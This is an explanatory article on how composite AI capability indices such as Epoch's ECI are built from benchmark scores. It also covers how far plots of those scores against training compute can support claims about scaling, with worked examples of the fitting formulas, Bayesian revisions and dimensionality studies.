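# Benchmark indices and training compute: what capability curves can and cannot show about scaling

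## What does a plot of capability against training compute claim to show?

Researchers who track AI progress often draw a chart with one dot for each model. The vertical axis shows the model's score on a composite index, a single number calculated from its results on many tests. The horizontal axis shows its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The dots tend to form a rising, roughly straight band with loose edges. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) drew such a chart in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found that estimated capability appeared to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

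Whether a plot of capability against training compute can predict the gain from a larger model depends on what the two axes measure and on why the dots rise. If the band of dots has stayed straight while compute grew by several powers of ten, and shows no bend at the right-hand end, a developer who uses ten times more compute for the next model appears to have reason to expect the same gain as from earlier tenfold increases.

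### The two axes

The vertical axis is built from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on individual benchmarks directly against compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations did little or no better than random guessing. Beyond that point, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more noise.

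A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones all score near the top. A composite index combines easy and hard benchmarks into one longer scale. The index that appears most often below is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI arbitrarily set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

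Epoch AI calculates the index scores from benchmark results alone, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute or release date. The chart's upward slope is therefore a finding, which it would not be if Epoch AI had built the scores on the assumption that bigger training runs make better models.

The horizontal axis is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform on decimal numbers. FLOP here is a count of operations, whereas FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day and would need more than three thousand years to reach 10²⁶, a figure that matters in current law.

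Training compute varies too widely to show clearly on a linear axis. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with fixed compute budgets as small as 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, a large language model of the time. On a linear axis one metre long, running from zero to 10²⁶ FLOP, Gopher would be less than six millimetres from the left edge, and the smallest experiment would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, running from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP, each tenfold increase takes up 12.5 centimetres, so the smallest experiment would be at about 10 centimetres and Gopher at about 72. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the capability score, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as many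 additional operations as the one before.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from this one simple process. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

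A model also uses compute after training, each time it answers a question. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they are allowed more of them. A chart of training compute leaves out this additional compute, even though it can raise a model's score. In the ranking that Ho and colleagues published, several entries include a setting as well as a name, such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", and each of those scores applies to the model at that setting.

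### Scaling laws in the original sense

A plot of capability against training compute gets much of its authority from scaling laws, which are an older and stricter kind of result. A scaling law, in the original sense, is a regularity in a series of controlled training runs. The vertical axis of a scaling-law plot shows pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

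Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of models of the transformer design, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on one collection of web pages. (Jared Kaplan, who led that work with Sam McCandlish, is also the author of the 2026 article on loss.) They found that loss fell as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

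Here $C$ is the training compute, $C_c$ is a constant, and the law assumes the model is the best size for that amount of compute and has enough training data. Because the exponent is small, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. But the relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues reported "no signs of deviation from these trends on the upper end". They added that performance would eventually have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

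Later formulas put that limit in. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory of deep learning, has a general version in which the loss falls towards a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The floor $L_\infty$ is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls $\alpha$ the "return-to-scale exponent" and treats such laws as local empirical models, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

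Hoffmann and colleagues showed how much can depend on the regime. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The floor $E$ corresponds to the unpredictability of the text itself. The 2020 paper advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments to the parameters over a run) for every model, regardless of how long it trained. Losses measured partway through a long schedule are too high, which made short training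 on less data look worse than it was.

To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. On a plot of capability against compute, Chinchilla would be directly above Gopher, and compute could not explain any of the gap.

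### A scatter of finished products

In a controlled series, the experimenter changes the compute and keeps the data, design and training procedure the same, or adjusts them by a stated rule. The slope then measures returns to scale, which are the capability gains from more training compute when the method is held fixed. In the chart of dots, each dot is a product that a company or laboratory chose to release. From one dot to the next, the year, data, design, reinforcement learning and thinking time during the test may all change along with the compute.

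Denain found that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older models trained with the same amount of compute, and attributed this to algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given capability with less computation. Since later models have generally had both better methods and more compute, a line fitted to all the models reflects both. To estimate what compute contributes, Ho and colleagues therefore measured the slope within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, instead of using their full chart. This within-family slope comes close to measuring returns to scale, unlike the cross-model slope, which is fitted to models from different developers and years.

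Commercial aims also affect where a model falls on the plot. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Chinchilla rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, and notes that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a small model that is cheap to run, and train it far beyond that ratio. Such a model lies further to the right because it used more training compute than its level of capability required. Its position therefore shows little about how capable a model the same compute could have produced.

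Denain's trends exclude many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because no compute estimates existed for them. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the post that launched the index, Epoch acknowledged that FLOP data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, and that smaller models get patchier testing. Compute figures are hardest to find at the right-hand end of the chart, where a bend would first appear.

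Perhaps for this reason, many charts put the date on the horizontal axis, which requires no compute estimates. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Such charts show how fast the field is progressing, but not what is causing the progress.

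### The argument from the missing bend

A lot of investment depends on whether the line continues. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Part of that capacity serves customers, but companies that use it for larger training runs are betting that returns to scale will hold up. Forecasters use the trend too. Ho and colleagues extended their line for the best models by three years, which gave a gain about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They warned that this forecast could be too high if compute growth slows.

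Lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy for capability. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. If methods improve quickly enough, a FLOP threshold will miss capable models.

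The step from a smooth curve to a conclusion about the future is common in current debate. After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as support for what the title asserts. Those figures run by date, so they need a further step before they bear on what extra compute bought. Spelled out for the chart of capability against compute, the argument goes as follows:

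1. The index measures capability, and a gain of ten points means the same anywhere on the scale. *How is a composite benchmark index built?* explains where the scores come from, and *Can one number measure capability, and are its units equal?* tests the premise.
2. The horizontal axis measures the compute that went into each model. *How is training compute estimated, and what does it leave out?* deals with this.
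3. The slope reflects compute, as opposed to better methods that arrived over the same years. This is the subject of *How much of the rise is due to compute?*
4. The line has no bend, meaning no lasting change of slope. *What does benchmark saturation do to the curve?* asks whether tests that have become too easy could hide or create one. *How do contamination and selection bias the curve?* does the same for test questions that leaked into training data and for the choice of which models and scores to plot.
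5. Therefore more compute will keep paying. *If no bend is visible, do returns to scale continue?* examines whether this follows even when the four premises are true.

Pretraining loss provides a partial check on these plots because it doesn't depend on a benchmark index. *Does pretraining loss tell the same story?* compares the loss record with the index record, and *What do the curves establish, and what would settle the rest?* draws the conclusions.

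## How is a composite benchmark index built?

A composite index has to combine benchmark scores even though nobody has tested every model on every benchmark. Developers choose which scores to report, independent testers concentrate on the newest models, and old benchmarks fall out of use once most models do well on them. A table with one row per model and one column per benchmark is therefore mostly empty. Ho and colleagues, whose method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible.

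### The formula

Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows from three quantities, all unknown at the start:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly the score climbs as capability passes difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that flattens near 0 and 100 percent.

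The curve is S-shaped because the score should rise roughly in line with capability between the point where a test is too hard for a model and the point where it is too easy, and the sigmoid makes the curve flatten gradually at each end. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one of them can probably do most of them, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope.

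Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, as 2.65, and that of the original GPT-4 of March 2023 as 1.60. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of σ(2 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.3), or about 79 percent, and GPT-4 a score of σ(−0.8), or about 31 percent. On a much harder benchmark, with the same slope but a difficulty of 4, GPT-5 gets about 6 percent and GPT-4 about 1 percent. The capability gap between the models is the same in both cases, but the gap in scores shrinks from 48 points to about 5.

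The formula gives each model a single capability number. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that capability is not literally one number but chose this form for simplicity. *Can one number measure capability, and are its units equal?* examines how much this simplification matters.

### Fitting the formula to the scores

Epoch AI produced some of the 1,324 scores by running benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, with a consistent set-up and many of the same models. It collected the rest from outside sources, where prompts and supporting software could differ between models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since a model with so few scores provides little overlap between benchmarks.

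The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\text{predicted}_n - \text{observed}_n)^2 + \frac{0.1}{M + 2B - 2}\left(\sum_{b}(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2) + \sum_{m} C_m^2\right)$$

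$N$ is the number of scores, $M$ the number of models and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The left-hand part is ordinary least squares. The right-hand part is a regularisation term, a small penalty on large values. It matters where the scores carry little information. If every model gets zero on a new benchmark, for instance, a difficulty of 6 fits about as well as a difficulty of 60, and the penalty steers the program to the smaller number. (Even so, Ho and colleagues suspected that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were too high.)

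The penalty hardly affects a model with many informative results. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the divisor $M + 2B - 2$ is 253. Placing GPT-5 at 2.65 adds about as much to the total as mispredicting one benchmark score by five percentage points.

A benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate depends on the model's score. Around 50 percent, a small change in capability visibly changes the expected score. Close to 0 or 100 percent, the same change has almost no effect, so the score provides little information about the model's exact capability. Nobody sets each benchmark's weight by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still matters a good deal.

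### Where the numbers on the scale come from

The predictions depend only on the product of the slope and the gap between capability and difficulty, so the scale is undetermined in two ways. First, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged. In the example above, GPT-5 would move to 3.65 and the benchmark to 3, and the predicted score would still be 79 percent. Second, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. GPT-5 would then be at 5.30 and the benchmark at 4, with a slope of 1. All these versions fit any benchmark data equally well, so choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

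Ho and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is therefore its distance above the level at which a model would be expected to score 50% on WinoGrande.

For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale again to fit its two anchor models. If $C_S$ and $C_G$ are the capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) on the original scale, the public score of any other model is:

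$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \cdot \frac{C_m - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. With GPT-5 at 2.65, one unit on their scale is worth about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 comes out at roughly 125. A slope of 2 becomes about 0.084 per ECI point, and every predicted score stays the same. This conversion is only an illustration, because the public index uses newer data and did not start from exactly this anchor. An Epoch AI researcher explained in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the score of 150 was for GPT-5 at its medium setting. Epoch's current documentation lists only "GPT-5".

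The formula can also convert an ECI score into an expected score on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last row of the table below applies the formula to Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score of 174.

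| ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Going from 20 to 80 percent takes a model about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is good at ranking models with ECI scores close to 145 but of little use for ranking today's best models. WeirdML ranks models less precisely but over a wider range.

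### Comparing models that never took the same test

GPT-4 and a model from late 2026 may have no benchmark in common, yet both get an ECI score. They can be compared because other models, tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, link the tests.

Suppose model A has taken only benchmark X and model B has taken only benchmark Y, and both scored 50 percent. We can't tell from these scores alone which model is more capable. Now suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and a third model, L, scored 73 percent on X and 27 percent on Y. These scores put L half a unit above the difficulty of X and half a unit below the difficulty of Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. A score of 50 percent means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so B is one unit more capable than A, which is about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the original scale.

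The same example shows how errors spread. If a badly chosen prompt had lowered L's score on Y to 18 percent, Y would have looked harder, and B's estimated capability would have risen by about 0.26, even though B's answers had not changed. That increase is nearly twice the gap between o3 and GPT-5 in the ranking by Ho and colleagues. The real fit uses many linking models at once, so one bad result has much less effect, but it can still distort the estimates where links are few.

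The index compares very easy and very hard benchmarks indirectly. A model that scores well on FrontierMath gets close to full marks on WinoGrande, and a model that does poorly on WinoGrande scores zero on FrontierMath. Hardly any model's scores are informative about both, so the estimated gap in difficulty between them depends on benchmarks of middling difficulty and the models tested on those. I would expect the index to be more reliable for comparing models of similar capability than for comparing those at opposite ends of the scale, but a long straight-line trend depends on the whole scale being accurate.

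### What goes into the index now

Epoch AI adds benchmarks over time. The launch version had nearly 40, the version described earlier had 41, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Epoch AI relies on developers' reported scores for the remaining 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande. These older tests help connect early models to the rest.

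Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means the best achievable result. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so a raw score of 70 percent becomes 60 percent (45 of the 75 points above guessing). Errors in the answer key lower the best achievable score. Epoch AI found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so a model could properly earn at most 57 percent, and a raw score of 40 percent becomes about 70 percent. If Epoch AI has miscounted the errors, this correction will be too large or too small.

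When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark, so one ECI score may combine results from different settings. Epoch AI also refits all the data together at each update, so a model's score can shift slightly when new results arrive for other models.

### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI kept the formula but replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

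Least squares produces one best set of values, so the analyst has to add error bars afterwards. Ho and colleagues did this by moving one model's capability up or down until the fitting error rose by 5 percent. These bars show how tightly the data constrain an estimate, but not the probability that the true value lies inside them. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the scores to narrow it. It produces many complete solutions, each with its own capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and better-supported values appear more often among them. A model's published ECI is now the average across these solutions, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

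The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they have little effect on the estimates. The fit estimates a typical slope and a typical noise level from all the benchmarks together, which helps with benchmarks that have few scores.

The new fit also treats misses differently. Under least squares, a five-point miss counts the same everywhere. In the Bayesian version each benchmark $b$ has its own noise level $\sigma_b$, and the expected scatter around a predicted score $\mu$ is:

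$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a noise level of 0.1, scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around a prediction of 50 percent, but only by about 4 points around a prediction of 95 percent. A five-point miss is therefore well within the expected scatter in the middle of the range but slightly outside it near the top. Epoch AI also tightened the entry rule. A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after the adjustments for guessing and errors, whereas any four scores used to be enough.

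Bogaart and colleagues report that these changes shifted scores by about one ECI point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and didn't notably change the score of any frontier model. The shape of the capability curve evidently doesn't depend on which of the two fitting methods is used. The main gain is in comparing models. GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking based on scores alone would not show this difference in certainty.

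Epoch AI rescales every solution so that the two anchor models get exactly their fixed scores. The anchors therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors.

The Bayesian fit cannot use perfect scores as they are. It uses a beta distribution, whose formula includes the logarithm of the distance between a score and 100 percent, and for a perfect score that logarithm is infinite. Epoch AI therefore trims perfect scores to 99.9 percent, which gives a logarithm of −6.9. Trimming to 99.99 percent would give −9.2. Under least squares, the same change would have almost no effect, because it would alter the observed score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem within days of the revision, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Strong models on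 old tests are most likely to get perfect scores, so an arbitrary cut-off could matter most for the models at the upper end of the curve.

### How splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, even for MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback they note is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both roughly doubles its weight.

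For example, suppose a model has scores on just two benchmarks, both with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. (The real index requires more.) It gets 79 percent on a coding test and 50 percent on a reading test. Ignoring the small penalty term, the least-squares estimate of its capability is 2.30, the value that predicts the average of the two scores, 64.5 percent. If the coding test is then split into halves that count as separate benchmarks, and the model gets 79 percent on each, the average of the three scores is 69.3 percent and the estimated capability rises to 2.41. At the conversion rate worked out above, that is a gain of between two and three ECI points, even though the model's answers have not changed.

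Epoch AI's current list includes some closely related benchmarks. It has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. These differ in difficulty, so they are not strict duplicates, but a skill that several related benchmarks test will affect the index more than a skill that only one tests. The Bayesian revision has the same problem because it also treats each benchmark score as a separate piece of evidence. Near-duplicates would also make its intervals too narrow, because the fit would count nearly the same information twice.

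### Averages and principal components

The simplest alternative is a weighted average. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares commercial models, averages scores from a chosen set of tests using fixed weights. An average is easy to check, and it works well when every model takes every test, but it can mislead when results are missing. Using the ECI formula with slopes of 2, GPT-4 should get about 77 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1. GPT-5 should get about 96 percent on that benchmark and 33 percent on one with a difficulty of 3. If GPT-4 has taken only the easy test and GPT-5 has taken both, their averages are 77 and 65 percent, so the weaker model ranks higher. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, ran simulations in four domains and found that rankings were substantially misleading when results were sparse and difficulty also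 varied widely.

A publisher can avoid this by running every test on every model. But once the strongest models approach full marks, the publisher has to bring in harder tests, and scores from before and after the change are no longer on the same scale. An average therefore works better for ranking this year's models than for drawing a curve across many years.

Principal component analysis uses the data to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination, the first principal component, can serve as a capability score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the technique in work that also assumes a relationship between capability and training compute, an assumption Ho and colleagues chose not to make. The standard method needs a complete table of scores, so researchers have to fill the gaps or discard models. It is also linear,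 so going from 89 to 99 percent on a test adds as much to the capability score as going from 45 to 55 percent, whereas under the ECI's sigmoid the former is a much larger gain in capability.

### Working with individual questions

Item response theory (IRT), the branch of educational testing that inspired the ECI, normally works with individual questions. Each question has its own difficulty and discrimination, which plays the same role as a benchmark's slope. Because the data are right and wrong answers instead of average scores, dividing a benchmark into two halves has no effect: the questions and answers stay the same. Part of the weighting problem remains, because a benchmark with 16,000 questions will count for far more than one with 200 unless the analyst corrects for it.

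Question-level data can also save a lot of testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It predicts a model's performance from 1 to 3 percent of the original questions.

However, *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for grounding AI evaluations in an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different IRT ability estimates. In the common version of IRT with one ability per model, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a test has two questions, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, and two models each answer a different one correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50 percent, but the model that answered the first question gets four times as much credit. This is sensible if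 the first question really is better evidence of ability, but an error in its estimated discrimination can make the ranking wrong.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests how good those estimates are. Psychologists developed the standard tools for exams with many test takers and a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks typically have far more questions and far fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may be skewed or bunched together, for example when many models come from a few families. Jiang and colleagues took question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three IRT models, and tried to recover the known values with four estimation methods. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods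 that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

An IRT model generated the simulated answers, so these experiments test the estimation methods only when IRT's assumptions hold. They can't show whether real models fit those assumptions, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the methods work in practice. The ECI uses 59 benchmarks instead of thousands of questions, which lets Epoch AI use the kind of slow, thorough method that is impractical at question level. But the ECI also covers few models by the standards of human testing, only 264, and many of them are closely related.

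### The indices from Anthropic and METR

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which adapts Epoch's code and adds proprietary benchmarks, according to published notes on Epoch AI and its index that draw on Anthropic's model documentation. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the AECI has the weak-link problem described above, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

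Private benchmarks let a developer keep the questions secret and write harder ones when needed, but they did not fully solve the problem of measuring the most capable models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Outsiders also can't rerun the calculation without the internal results.

The METR Capability Index (MCI) has a narrower purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, builds it from its own evaluations. The index appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses how far public models have the skills that could speed up AI research. A model that improves at research engineering but not at recalling facts could therefore rise faster on the MCI than on the ECI without either index being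 wrong.

The three indices share some data. Most of the models in the AECI come from Epoch's dataset, and METR's time-horizon results are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. A straight line in all three is therefore weaker support than it would be if the indices were independent.

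## Can one number measure capability, and are its units equal?

The ECI, the AECI and the MCI each summarize a model's capability as one number. That number may combine several distinct abilities, and its units may not be equal, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may reflect a larger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain at the top. Unequal units matter most for the shape of the curve, because they could create or hide a bend.

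### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues checked their index by using it to predict the same benchmark scores they had fitted it to. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average score every time. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures show how well one number summarises known results, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

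Some of the prediction errors had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

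The benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields, so a model that does well on mathematics tests usually does well on coding tests too.

Benchmarks agree partly because they cover many years of models. A 2025 model will outscore GPT-2 on almost any test, so scores across that span correlate strongly even if the benchmarks measure different skills. Rankings can differ much more among models released within a few months of each other. A single number is therefore better at separating generations of models than at ranking models released around the same time.

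### The "Claudiness" component

Principal component analysis can show what one number leaves out. After the first principal component, it finds a second weighted combination of benchmarks, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) applied this method to the data behind the ECI.

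The largest component captured about half of the variance. All of its main weights were positive and similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it looks like general capability. When Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, only one other component stood out from the noise, and it barely did. Its weights were positive for tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

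Burnham filled each gap in the table of scores using the five most similar models. This can make the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a filled-in score follows the common pattern by construction.

A dominant component has two possible explanations, with different consequences for scaling. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Burnham thinks Claudiness slightly favours the contingent one, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If that's right, more compute would raise the whole index only while developers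 also kept paying for data and training in each skill.

### The number of dimensions depends on the tests

Researchers who look for more dimensions tend to find them, but the dimensions differ between studies. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, applies a version of item response theory that allows several abilities per model. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without using information about what each benchmark was for. Ai2 found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when it repeated the analysis.

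All six benchmarks that Ai2 chose as reasoning tests correlated strongly with the reasoning dimension (0.67 to 0.97). BBQ, a test of social bias, also correlated strongly (0.85), apparently because its questions require some reasoning. WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for building weapons, correlated at −0.89 because models score higher on it when they don't supply the answer. An index that included WMDP scored this way would therefore give lower scores to models that know more.

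The six reasoning tests are evidence for a single capability dimension, but a narrow one, since none of them involves images or long tasks with tools. The number of safety dimensions also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Ai2's ten safety benchmarks produced one, whereas *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three in its eight: strictness of refusals, truthfulness and contextual harm. Studies of general ability disagree too. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors and one by Ilić that found only one.

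The limits of a single scale are especially clear when people are compared with models. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the reverse pattern, and no single ranking can reproduce both results. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore places people and models on four scales: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The four-scale model predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version.

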